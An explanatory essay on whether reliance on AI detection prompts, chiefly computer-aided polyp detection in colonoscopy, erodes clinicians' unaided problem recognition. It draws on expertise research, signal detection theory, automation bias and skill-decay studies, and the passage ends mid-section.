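# How relying on AI to spot patterns can erode the human ability to recognise problems unaided

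## How people learn to recognise problems

Many jobs depend on someone noticing a problem before anyone has pointed it out. A radiologist has to see the tumour on a scan, and a pilot has to see that an instrument has stopped giving true readings. Software now detects some of these problems and prompts people with a box on a screen, an alarm or a suggested diagnosis. People who work with prompts every day may lose some of their ability to notice problems without them, and people who train with prompts may never acquire it. How likely that is depends on how people develop the ability.

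During a colonoscopy, a clinician passes a flexible tube with a camera at its tip to the far end of the patient's large bowel. She then draws it slowly back, watching the bowel wall on a screen for polyps, growths some of which can turn into cancer. Halfway back, an AI system draws a box near the edge of the picture, around something she had not yet seen. She looks there, finds a flat bump almost the same colour as the surrounding tissue, judges that it is a polyp and removes it.

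Her response had three steps: noticing that patch of bowel, identifying what it was, and deciding what to do about it. Without the software, she would have done all three herself. The software did the first step and a little of the second, since it draws a box only around things that resemble polyps. Recognition covers noticing and identifying. It means seeing that a situation is of a certain kind, before choosing a response. It is unaided when nothing has prompted the person and nobody has told her there is anything to find.

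This type of software is called computer-aided detection, or CADe. Developers typically train it on images in which experts have marked the polyps. During an examination, it analyses the video in real time and marks regions that look similar, but it does not name a disease or recommend a treatment. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) deals with different tools, which produce, rank or explain diagnoses and treatment plans. Doctors who consult those tools usually already know that the patient has a problem, but during a colonoscopy CADe may mark something the clinician did not know was there.

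People can often confirm what they could not have found. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), give the example of a puzzle that asks for a single word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly think of "sky", yet everyone accepts it on hearing it. Similarly, the chess champions Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not see on their own but recognised once someone had led them through. A clinician who reliably confirms polyps marked by AI has therefore shown that she can identify them, but not that she would have noticed them unaided.

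### Stored patterns

The classic evidence on how experts notice things also comes from chess. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters start from better moves than weaker players do, but don't search through more of them. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) investigated what the master sees that makes this possible. They showed players a position from a real game for five seconds, hid it, and had them rebuild it from memory. With 24 to 26 pieces on the board, a master put about 16 in the right place, a strong amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

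So the master had no better memory in general. His short-term memory held only about five items, like anyone else's, but each item was bigger. He saw a group of pieces that attacked or defended one another as a single unit, or chunk, because he had seen such groups many times before. He was not relying on memories of particular games either. In another set of nine positions, he recognised four, but he did only slightly better on those (83% of pieces correct) than on the rest (79%). Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and that a strong player needs about a decade of serious play to learn them.

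Chase and Simon tested only three people, and later work has corrected their result for random boards. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) pooled 28 samples with 903 participants, from fields that included chess, music and computer programming. Experts kept an advantage even on scrambled material. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or about 0.29 after a correction for weak results that researchers had probably left unpublished. Sala and Gobet suggest that a few small familiar groups survive any shuffle by chance, and that experts pick out more of them because they know more of them. This fits the idea of stored patterns rather well. Still, rebuilding a board from memory is not the same task as noticing a threat during a game, so evidence closer to real work has to come from other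 studies.

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents they had handled. The interviews covered 156 points at which a commander could have acted in more than one way. Commanders showed signs of weighing options against each other at fewer than 12% of these points. At over 80%, they recognised the situation as typical of a kind they knew, and a course of action came to mind with it. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. The commander matches the scene to a stored prototype, which supplies a first plan. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the plan, then uses it, adjusts it, or drops it for the next one.

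A prototype also gives people expectations, and they notice many problems because those expectations are not met. At a fire in a plastics factory, one commander aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the heart of the fire. When it did not, he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Someone who did not expect the change would not have noticed its absence. These accounts are commanders' own recollections of unusual incidents, most of them from the preceding year, and the commanders may remember events as neater than they were. But they rarely described choosing between options, even though the interviewers began by probing for such choices.

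Experts often cannot say which cues they use. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers took them through specific incidents in detail and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Until the researchers wrote the cues down and built a training programme to teach them, the knowledge existed only in people who had looked after many sick infants.

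In medical education, *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes a doctor's knowledge of a disease as an illness script, a network that links the conditions under which the disease arises, what goes wrong in the body, and the resulting signs and symptoms. A few early cues bring the whole script to mind, mostly without conscious effort. For example, when a young woman comes in clutching the left side of her head and says the pain started slowly, the doctor thinks of migraine and expects the pain to be severe and throbbing and to come with sensitivity to light. If she also has a fever, which does not fit the migraine script, the doctor thinks of brain abscess too and starts to look for evidence that would separate the two. A student who does not know what migraine normally looks like has no reason to find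 the fever odd.

Learners develop scripts from the cases they see, so a teacher cannot give them a complete set. Lubarsky and colleagues recommend that beginners see common diseases in their typical form first, and that learners at every stage also see rarer ones, for which they probably have no script. Greengrass notes that a clinician's expertise is therefore uneven. She may need little help with one type of case and a good deal with another, depending on which cases she has seen. This theory of how doctors organise knowledge is better at explaining why experienced doctors are quick than at predicting how many cases a learner needs.

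### Learning to see

Scripts and prototypes describe knowledge about situations, but finding a flat polyp on a moving video also requires a more basic change in what the eye picks out. Psychologists call this perceptual learning. Through practice with a kind of stimulus, people become able to extract information from it that they could not extract before. They often cannot fully describe what they have learned to see. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* points out that almost anyone can tell a man's face from a woman's by combining many cues, each unreliable on its own, but few could list the cues.

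The same paper contrasts this with the way trainee radiologists usually learn to read X-rays. Their teachers give them rules, but seldom group many examples of the same type of image together or tell them the right answer straight away. Perceptual training instead shows trainees many examples in quick succession and gives the answer after each. Studies in radiology, dermatology and the microscopic examination of tissue have found rapid and substantial gains from this training, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*.

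In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, people with no medical background developed separable abilities after brief training on medical images, some for noticing that an abnormality was present and others for identifying its type. Part of their improvement also depended on how well they had learned what a normal image looks like, so a person who looks closely only at abnormal images may miss some of what they need to learn.

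*Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* found that people who practised finding tumours in chest X-rays could apply only some of what they learned to new images. The rest was specific to the images they had trained on, whose backgrounds they had learned largely one by one. This is a reason to train people on many varied cases rather than repeat the same few until they score well.

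### When experience teaches and when it does not

Experience does not always produce skill. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied the successes of experts. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* to find out where they disagreed, but they agreed that intuitive skill depends on two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relations between what a person can observe and what is true or will happen next. The person also needs a proper chance to learn those cues through prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback.

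Firefighting and infant care meet the first condition fairly well, since a building about to collapse probably gives some sign of it. Predicting the price of a single stock does not, because traders would already have acted on any public signal that predicted it. People can also learn the wrong lesson in a regular environment if the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

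The two conditions apply to each task separately. Auditors can be expert at checking accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud, and Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is the norm. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct, because correct and mistaken intuitions feel the same. People whose skill is declining may therefore not notice it.

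Colonoscopy easily passes the first test, because software can pick out polyps from the video, so the video must contain valid cues. Feedback is less reliable. When a clinician removes a growth, a pathologist can examine it and report what it was, and when she looks closely at a suspicious fold and finds nothing, she learns that too. But when she misses a polyp, she may not find out for years, if ever, so she learns least from missed polyps, which are the most important errors.

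### Measuring recognition

The number of polyps a clinician finds is not enough to show whether she has become worse at noticing them. She may find fewer because she has become less able to tell polyps from harmless tissue, or because she has become more reluctant to call something a polyp. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

The theory starts from a test in which the researcher knows the right answers. Suppose a clinician looks at 200 still images of bowel, 100 with a polyp and 100 without, and answers "polyp" or "no polyp" to each. If the image has a polyp, "polyp" is a hit and "no polyp" is a miss. If it has none, "polyp" is a false alarm and "no polyp" is a correct rejection. The hit rate (hits as a share of the images with a polyp) and the false-alarm rate (false alarms as a share of the images without) fully summarise the results.

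Every image, on this theory, gives her some impression of "polyp-ness". Images with polyps give a stronger impression on average, but a bubble or an awkward fold can give a strong one too, and a flat polyp a weak one, so the two sets of impressions overlap. She answers "polyp" whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. How far apart the two sets lie is her discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"). Where she puts the threshold is her response criterion, written c. In the simplest version, which assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width,

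d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means she cannot tell the two kinds of image apart. A positive c means she wants more evidence than a neutral observer before she says "polyp", and a negative c means she wants less.

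Here are three invented results for the same clinician:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later test, version A | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later test, version B | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

In both versions of the later test, she misses 31 polyps, up from 16. In version A, she can recognise polyps as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting them, so a reminder to report anything doubtful might reduce her misses. In version B, she has become worse at telling polyps from normal tissue, so she finds fewer polyps and raises more false alarms. A reminder would not fix this, because lowering her threshold would help her catch some of the missed polyps but cause even more false alarms.

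The calculation requires a known answer for every image, including the harmless ones. It works with a prepared set of images but not with an ordinary colonoscopy, because nobody knows how many polyps the clinician missed.

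## What it means to lose unaided recognition

Suppose the clinician in the colonoscopy example works with CADe for a year, and then the software breaks down. Without it, she finds polyps in fewer patients than she used to. She may have become worse at noticing them, or she may have had a tiring week or patients with fewer polyps. To choose between these explanations, we need a more exact idea of what she would have lost.

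A person has lost unaided recognition of a type of problem if, after relying on prompts for a time, she notices a smaller share of those problems without prompts than she did before, or than she would by now if she had not relied on them. The definition treats each type of problem separately because a clinician could get worse at noticing flat polyps but stay as good at noticing large ones. It uses a share because the number of polyps she notices also depends on how many her patients have.

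Comparing a clinician with her past self can give a different answer from comparing her with how she would have performed without CADe. Imagine a trainee who works with CADe for a year, and the share of polyps she notices unaided rises from 40% to 60%. If she would have reached 75% without it, relying on it has left her 15 percentage points lower, even though she has improved. An older clinician may fall from 80% to 70% because her eyesight is failing, and would have fallen just as far without the software. Only a comparison with what would otherwise have happened can show whether reliance caused the change. Nobody can observe how the same person would have performed without CADe, so researchers have to estimate it from similar people who worked without prompts.

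If the loss goes far enough, a person may notice a type of problem only when prompted. "Outsourced recognition" is a useful label for this dependence on prompts, though it is not an established technical term.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

*Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025), a short article in *The Lancet*, describes a growing concern about doctors who hand tasks and reasoning over to AI. They may lose skills they have (deskilling), fail to become competent in the first place (never-skilling), or adopt the AI's errors and biases (mis-skilling).

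Deskilling is the broadest of these terms. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) defines it in general as a reduction in the skill that a task requires, and in medicine as the gradual erosion of independent clinical reasoning. The first can happen without the second. If a hospital lets less experienced staff read scans because software marks the suspicious areas, the task requires less skill, but no individual has necessarily become worse at it.

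Even when deskilling means a change in the person, it covers much more than losing the ability to notice problems. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) reviews accounts that attribute it to lack of practice or to a habit of giving in to mistaken advice, as well as concerns that doctors will merely approve the software's judgements instead of forming their own. A colonoscopist could also lose skill at steering the tube or judging which growths to remove. Losing unaided recognition is one form of deskilling, provided the person had the skill to begin with.

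Germenis adds a case in which the skill stays the same but the disease categories change. Precision medicine groups patients by factors such as molecular features and predicted risk, which can split a familiar disease into several or connect diseases once treated as separate. A doctor who learned the older categories may recognise them as well as ever and still miss distinctions that now determine treatment. Germenis calls this "ontological deskilling". It does not meet the definition above, because the doctor still notices everything she used to. But careless researchers could mistake it for a loss, so a before-and-after test has to use the same categories both times.

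In never-skilling, a person stays below the level she would otherwise have reached, though she does not fall below her own past level. Grover's *Neverskilling* describes learners who have AI from the start and never build certain perceptual abilities because the system always does the task. The review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses "upskilling inhibition" for something slightly different, a reduction in people's opportunities to acquire a skill. A trainee with fewer opportunities could still become competent if the remaining ones teach her enough.

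Writers also differ over who can suffer from never-skilling. *AI In Dental Education*, following a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*, applies the term to people in early training and uses "deskilling" for experienced clinicians. Greengrass extends never-skilling to senior doctors. A doctor with decades of experience is still a beginner with a disease she has never seen, and if AI identifies it before she has tried to work it out, she may not form an illness script for it.

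Cottingham (2026) describes three processes that might be involved. AI may supply the answers, so students never need to develop the reasoning. They may not learn when to trust its output and when to check it. They may also stop monitoring their own reasoning and noticing when they are uncertain. Only the first process, through lack of practice, would directly prevent students from learning to recognise a problem. The other two affect how well they handle the AI's answers and their own doubts.

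For now, never-skilling is a prediction. According to Developments Today, the *Nature Medicine* article relies on learning theory and early warning signs from outside medicine, and does not claim direct evidence from medical education. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) also reports that there is no direct evidence yet.

Mis-skilling differs from both because the person learns something wrong. Suppose a CADe system regularly fails to mark one kind of flat polyp. A trainee who assumes that unmarked tissue is healthy may come to see those polyps as normal bowel, and then she will miss them whether or not the software is on. Tsim and colleagues think this is harder to correct than a missing skill, because she has to suppress the wrong pattern before she can learn the right one.

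A randomised trial has been cited as direct evidence of mis-skilling, in which people learn errors from AI. Medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than they would be expected to make with no explanation, and their confidence stopped tracking whether they were right. But bad advice can also worsen people's decisions only while it is in front of them. To establish mis-skilling, researchers would need to show that students repeat the error on later cases without the AI.

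### Automation bias

Automation bias means giving a system's output too much weight. It can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, or errors of commission, where they follow the system's incorrect advice instead of their own correct judgement. For example, a clinician might overlook a polyp because the system drew no box around it, or remove a harmless fold of tissue because the system marked it.

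Both errors happen while the system is running, and people can make them even if their own recognition is as good as ever. A clinician who waits for the software's boxes instead of scanning the bowel wall will probably overlook polyps that the software misses. If she scans the wall properly again as soon as she switches the software off, she has shown automation bias but has not lost any unaided recognition.

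A single omission error is hard to interpret, though. When the software raises no alert, the clinician has to spot the polyp herself, and she could miss it because she relied too heavily on the software or because her own recognition has declined. A researcher could test her on similar videos with the software on and off. If she finds polyps of that kind only when it is off, she was probably relying on it too heavily. If she misses them either way but used to find them, she may have lost some of her ability to notice them.

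### Knowing enough without noticing

People can have all the knowledge a problem requires and still not use it, because nothing brings it to mind. Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) demonstrated this with a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

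Before trying the puzzle, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so he sends small groups down different roads to arrive at the same time. In one experiment, the researchers told students to use the story to help with the puzzle. Of the 47 who had read it, 76% suggested aiming rays from different directions, compared with 8% of 50 students who had read no story.

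Those students did not have to notice for themselves that the story was relevant. In a later experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly to test their recall, and tried the tumour puzzle after a short break. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, but not which one or how, and 11 of those 12 solved the puzzle. A much smaller share of the 15 who received no hint solved it.

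Pedone et al. (2001), summarising Gick and Holyoak's experiments, report that about 10% of people solved the puzzle without reading a story. About 30% solved it after reading the story but before any hint, and roughly another 50% did so after a hint. So about 80% of those who read the story could use it, but fewer than half of them did so without help. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, went on to test two ideas about what makes the difference. One is that people notice an analogy when something in the new problem reminds them of the old one. The other is that they apply a solution more easily once they have drawn a general pattern from particular examples.

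A hint does not always help so much. *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving* (2025) used the same puzzle and again found that few people solved it unprompted. Among participants who had understood the story, only 34% succeeded after a hint when the story described the spatial layout explicitly, and 15% when it did not, so many of them evidently needed more than a reminder.

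These experiments show that a test that tells people which knowledge to use can overestimate what they would notice for themselves. They don't show that prompts make people worse at noticing things, because nobody in them had relied on prompts for long. The students also lacked years of practice, and they had weaker cues than a clinician does, because an army has little in common on the surface with a beam of radiation, whereas one polyp often looks like another.

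The education researchers Perkins and Tishman describe a similar gap in everyday reasoning in a chapter of *Intelligence and Personality*, edited by Collis and Messick (2001). In a series of studies, people considered public questions such as whether a deposit on bottles would reduce litter. Most argued for one side and said hardly anything about the other. Law students were just as one-sided, although lawyers need to anticipate an opponent's case. The correlation between IQ and attention to the other side was zero, but people with higher IQs tended to give more elaborate arguments for the side they preferred. Later studies confirmed that people could argue the other side when they had not done so, so lack of ability does not explain the omission.

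Perkins, Jay and Tishman (1993) proposed in *Beyond Abilities* that good thinking depends on ability, inclination and sensitivity to occasion. A person needs to be able to do something, be willing to make the effort, and notice that the situation calls for it. Someone can have either the inclination or the sensitivity without the other. Perkins and Tishman point out that intelligence tests mostly don't measure these two, because people taking a test know what they are supposed to do and have good reason to try.

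The law students' results cannot show which of these was missing, because the students may not have thought of the other side, or may have thought of it and left it out. *Intelligence in the Wild* describes a more direct test of sensitivity. People read a story whose characters reason badly, underline any passage where they see a shortcoming, and explain why in the margin. They have to find the passages themselves, but they know they are looking for bad reasoning, which people in daily life usually don't. In the preface to *Intelligence and Personality*, Collis writes that poor detection of such shortcomings may be the main source of people's difficulties.

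A clinician who can identify a polyp when computer-aided detection (CADe) draws a box around it has the ability to recognise polyps. Whether she examines every fold closely depends partly on her inclination, and whether she notices a faint bump depends on her sensitivity. A year of using CADe could reduce her inclination or sensitivity without affecting her ability. She would then notice fewer polyps on her own, so the definition counts either change as a loss of unaided recognition, but the two would probably need different remedies.

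### A worked example

Signal detection theory can distinguish some of the possible causes of a decline. Suppose the clinician takes a test on prepared images, without prompts, before she starts to use CADe and again a year later. Here are her first results and two invented versions of her later ones:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
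| After, case A | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| After, case B | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The first d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. In case A it is 0.25 − (−1.88), which is also about 2.1, and in case B it is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5.

In both cases, she now misses 40 polyps in every 100 instead of 20. In case A, only her threshold has moved, so returning to the old threshold would restore her old results. In case B, her discrimination has fallen. She could catch 80% of polyps again by lowering her threshold, but her false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to about 24%.

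In case B, c has also risen, from 0.2 to 0.5, but she doesn't seem to have become more cautious. Her false-alarm rate is still 10%, which suggests that harmless tissue has to look just as suspicious as before for her to report it. The rise can occur without any change in her threshold because c measures how far the threshold is from the midpoint between the average impressions that polyps and harmless tissue make on her. If polyps now make a weaker impression, that midpoint is lower, so the same threshold is further above it.

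A lower d′ does not always mean that she has become worse at telling polyps from normal tissue either. Suppose the test uses video, and she examines three-quarters of the places where there might be a polyp and ignores the rest. She judges the places she examines as well as ever, but her hit rate falls from 80% to 60% and her false-alarm rate from 10% to 7.5%. The formula then gives a d′ of about 1.7, although she would regain her earlier d′ just by looking everywhere again.

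The test also needs enough images. With 100 of each kind, the fall from 2.1 to 1.5 is a little under twice its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a comparison, so chance could quite easily produce much of it. About 400 images of each kind would halve the standard error and make cases A and B much easier to tell apart.

A clinician could do well even on a large test of this kind and still overlook polyps during a long list of ordinary examinations. In the test, she knows that some of the images contain polyps, and her only task is to look for them.

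### Hard cases

A doctor's first day without AI goes badly, but after a week of working unaided she is as good as she ever was. She did briefly lose unaided recognition, since on that first day she noticed less than she used to, and some of her patients may have suffered for it. Greengrass cites memory research which suggests that disuse usually weakens people's access to knowledge more than the knowledge itself, so they can often recover it quickly. He expects that a doctor who is losing a skill will at first confuse similar diseases, often choosing the more familiar one, rather than forget any of them completely. A study that tested this doctor only on the first day could make the loss look permanent, and one that tested her only after a month would miss it.

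A pilot may fail to notice that his airspeed reading has frozen, yet explain the fault and its likely causes perfectly when an instructor later asks what a frozen reading would mean. The question worked like Gick and Holyoak's hint, because it pointed him to the knowledge he needed. Missing the fault does not by itself show that he has lost unaided recognition, since pilots who have never relied on automatic alerts miss faults too. He has lost it only if he now misses such faults more often than he did before, or than he would have without the alerts. A written exam on instrument faults could not settle this, because every question would prompt him to think about them.

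A trainee who has never worked without CADe has no earlier unaided performance to compare with. If she does badly when she first works without it, her results should be compared with those of trainees who had similar experience but learned without CADe. If they do better and are otherwise like her, relying on CADe has probably held her back. "Never-skilling" may still be too strong a word, because even if she has not learned the skill by the end of training, a few weeks of unaided practice might be enough for her to catch up.

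Greengrass argues that one unaided test cannot distinguish an experienced clinician who has lost a diagnostic skill from a trainee who never learned it, because both might get the same score. How quickly they improve with practice might distinguish them. People often relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, even when they cannot recall or recognise it beforehand, so the clinician should improve quickly, while the trainee should take about as long as any other beginner. This prediction concerns diagnostic reasoning and may not hold for spotting polyps, because Greengrass excludes purely perceptual tasks from his framework.

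Attention can also shift from one type of problem to another. Suppose a radiologist has software that marks lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers. She starts spending less time on the lungs and more on the bones, and she finds fractures she would once have missed. If she keeps this habit when the software is off and misses more nodules than she used to, she has lost unaided recognition of nodules and gained some for fractures. Whether her patients are better off depends on how serious the extra findings and misses are, and on how often she works without the software. If she can still find as many nodules as before when asked to search the lungs, she has only changed where she looks, which may be fairly easy to reverse.

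### Telling the cases apart

No single test can separate all these possibilities. Researchers would need to test people before they start to use the tool, and to follow a similar group who work without it. They could then combine several measurements:

| Measurement | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Similar cases with the AI on and off | If people miss problems only while it is on, they have automation bias. If they miss more than before when it is off, they have lost unaided recognition. |
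| Prepared images with known answers, without AI | A lower d′ means worse discrimination or less careful looking. A higher c with the same d′ means more caution about reporting. |
| A record of where people look | They may have looked straight at a problem without reporting it, or never looked at it. |
| A known problem in routine work, with and without a warning | If people notice it only after a warning, they can still recognise it but no longer do so on their own. |
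| Repeated unaided tests during retraining, alongside beginners | Rapid improvement suggests that people once had the skill. Improvement at a beginner's pace suggests that they never acquired it. |
| Images that the AI is known to get wrong | If people make the same mistakes without the AI, and a comparison group does not, they have probably learned its errors. |
| Counts of every type of finding | More findings of one type and fewer of another suggest that attention has shifted. |

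It helps to ask people how sure they are of each answer on the prepared images. Researchers can then calculate the hit and false-alarm rates twice, first counting only the confident answers and then including the doubtful ones. This way, they can see how well a person would do with a stricter or looser threshold without having to persuade her to adopt one.

The closest test of unaided recognition is to place a known problem in someone's routine work without warning them, but this is also the hardest test to carry out. An instructor can freeze an instrument in a flight simulator without telling the pilot, and a hospital can slip an old scan with a confirmed tumour into a radiologist's usual pile. Nobody can add a polyp to a living patient's bowel, so researchers studying colonoscopy have to choose between recorded examinations, where they can establish the right answers but the clinician knows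 she is being tested, and real ones, where she works normally but nobody knows how much she missed.

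## Why relying on prompts might weaken recognition

Psychologists worried about automation and skill long before clinicians had CADe. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People keep a skill by using it, so an operator who has only watched for months is out of practice when she has to take over. She usually takes over because something unusual has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than normal.

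Bainbridge applied this to knowledge as well as manual control, because people quickly recall what they use often. She also thought the first automated plants would hide the problem, because the people monitoring them had learned the job by doing it by hand, which their successors would not have done. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* similarly argues that workers who think less about a task because an AI system does it may be unprepared to step in when the system fails.

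Prompts would weaken recognition in this way only if people rely on the software to spot problems, their own ability to do so fades without practice, the practice they still get is too little to maintain it, and they do not notice the loss in time to correct it. Any of these conditions could prove false. Clinicians may search as thoroughly with CADe as without it, and so lose no practice. A little practice may be enough to maintain their skill. They may also notice that they are slipping and practise more to recover.

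### Do people leave the noticing to the software?

Searching carefully takes effort, and good software reduces how much that effort adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clinician working alone would find 80 of every 100 polyps and that CADe marks 95. If she checks every place it marks, her own search can add only the remaining five, of which she might find four. Her search would then contribute four polyps instead of 80, so she might start to search less thoroughly without deciding to.

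Radiologists who read mammograms, X-rays of the breast, have often searched each image unaided, then looked again after seeing detection software's marks. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) used eye tracking to test whether people search less carefully the first time if they know that marks will follow. Fifty-two people without medical expertise searched 100 artificial images, with and without the software, for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of cancer. The eye tracker worked for 48 of them.

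Before the marks appeared, people looked at less of the image than they did when no marks were coming. The reported statistics imply that the average drop was about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the individual drops, so roughly four in five people probably covered less. Yet Du-Crow and colleagues detected no significant difference in how often people found the clusters that the software failed to mark. Perhaps people skipped parts of the image where they would have found little anyway, or made up for it when they looked again. The experiment is good evidence that people search differently when they expect help, but much weaker evidence about radiologists, who have years of search habits.

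In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) used a task closer to real work. They tested 21 doctors and nurses, of whom 10 were new to colonoscopy and 11 were experienced. Participants watched the same 29 short videos twice, three weeks apart, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. In one session, computer-aided detection (CADe) software drew boxes around possible polyps, and in the other it did not. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained none, but the software drew at least one false box in each.

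The eye tracker worked for 17 participants. With CADe, the median distance their eyes travelled fell from 249 to 233 cm (about 6.5%). In the videos without polyps, it fell from 369 to 330 cm (about 11%). The reduction was larger among experienced participants (8%) than among novices (3%). Troya and colleagues suspect that people kept their gaze still while they waited for a box to appear.

Some of the reduction in eye movement may instead have come from participants pausing to check the software's suggestions, since they looked at false boxes for about 44% of the time that the boxes were on the screen. They found a median of 16 out of 17 polyps both with and without CADe, but that is so close to a perfect score that the test could hardly have revealed a small decline. Participants also didn't have to steer the tube, so they could give the screen more attention than a clinician can during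 a real examination.

Some users may search first and treat the prompt as a check. The reaction times in this experiment fit that idea fairly well. The software took a median of 1.2 seconds to mark a polyp after it appeared. People took 3.0 seconds to press the button without CADe and 2.9 seconds with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they had waited for boxes and accepted them, they should have become faster. Troya and colleagues suggest that checking each box may have used up the time the box saved, in which case people used the boxes to decide where to look but still judged for themselves what was there.

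Radiologists also don't follow prompts automatically. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the marks the software made on mammograms. Health Imaging's *AJR*, a news report on Nishikawa's research, adds that less experienced radiologists relied on the software more often and ignored fewer of its correct marks. But a radiologist can ignore a mark without having searched the rest of the image. The software also raised many false alarms, so radiologists had good reason to distrust it. They would have less reason to distrust a more accurate system.

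*Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that, at least under a heavy workload, relying on an automated aid does more harm than good once its accuracy falls below about 70%. Some people kept relying on such aids even when they would have done better without them. Many users probably hand over part of the search, but nobody has shown that they typically hand over all of it.

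### Does the ability to notice fade?

Researchers study skill decay by testing people some time after they have learned a task and stopped doing it. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training (0.01 standard deviations), but had lost 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would by then do worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

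How much skill people lose also depends on the task. Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more skill at mental tasks than at physical ones, and more at tasks where accuracy counts than at those where speed does. This suggests that recognition, which is mostly mental and has to be accurate, is more likely to fade.

A later analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found smaller losses. Across 111 results from 35 manuscripts, the average loss was 0.38 standard deviations. It was 0.08 for gaps of less than a day and ranged from 0.24 to 0.84 for longer gaps. Losses tended to grow with the length of the gap, but not steadily. People also lost more on mentally demanding tasks and on "closed-loop" tasks, which have a definite beginning and end, like a checklist before take-off. Watching a moving video for polyps is mentally demanding, which suggests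 greater loss, but it is also continuous, which suggests less.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, most of which tested people after fairly short gaps. It draws on a far larger set, 1,344 results from 457 reports, but covers skills that involve movement, so it is more relevant to steering the tube than to spotting what appears on the screen.

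A clinician who uses CADe still does colonoscopies and, at most, stops doing one part of the job. Applying this research to CADe therefore means assuming that people can lose a component of a skill in the same way as a whole one. Macnamara and colleagues argue that they can. Their main evidence comes from pilots, some of whom performed worse without automation the more they had flown with it. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than an autopilot, because it takes over more of the thinking, and mental skills fade faster. This prediction is reasonable, but when they made it, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

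Visual skills may be an exception to the general pattern. In *The time course of learning a visual skill* (1993), Karni and Sagi trained people to pick out a small patch of lines that differed from its background in a briefly flashed image. The participants kept almost all of their improvement for at least two to three years. If recognising polyps is similar, a clinician could work with CADe for a long time and still see a flat polyp as clearly as before when she looks at it.

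A clinician would still have to look at a polyp to recognise it. In Karni and Sagi's task, people knew what to look for and roughly where it would appear. A clinician has to move the camera around folds and keep searching when most of what she sees is healthy. Her ability to recognise polyps might last for years while her habit of searching every fold weakened within weeks. No study has yet measured the two separately in people who use CADe, so the research on skill decay gives reason to expect some loss but isn't enough to predict how much.

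### Is the remaining practice enough?

A clinician who uses CADe still gets some practice at spotting polyps unaided. She may work some days in a clinic that doesn't have it. Even with the software on, she will notice some polyps before it marks them and others that it never marks.

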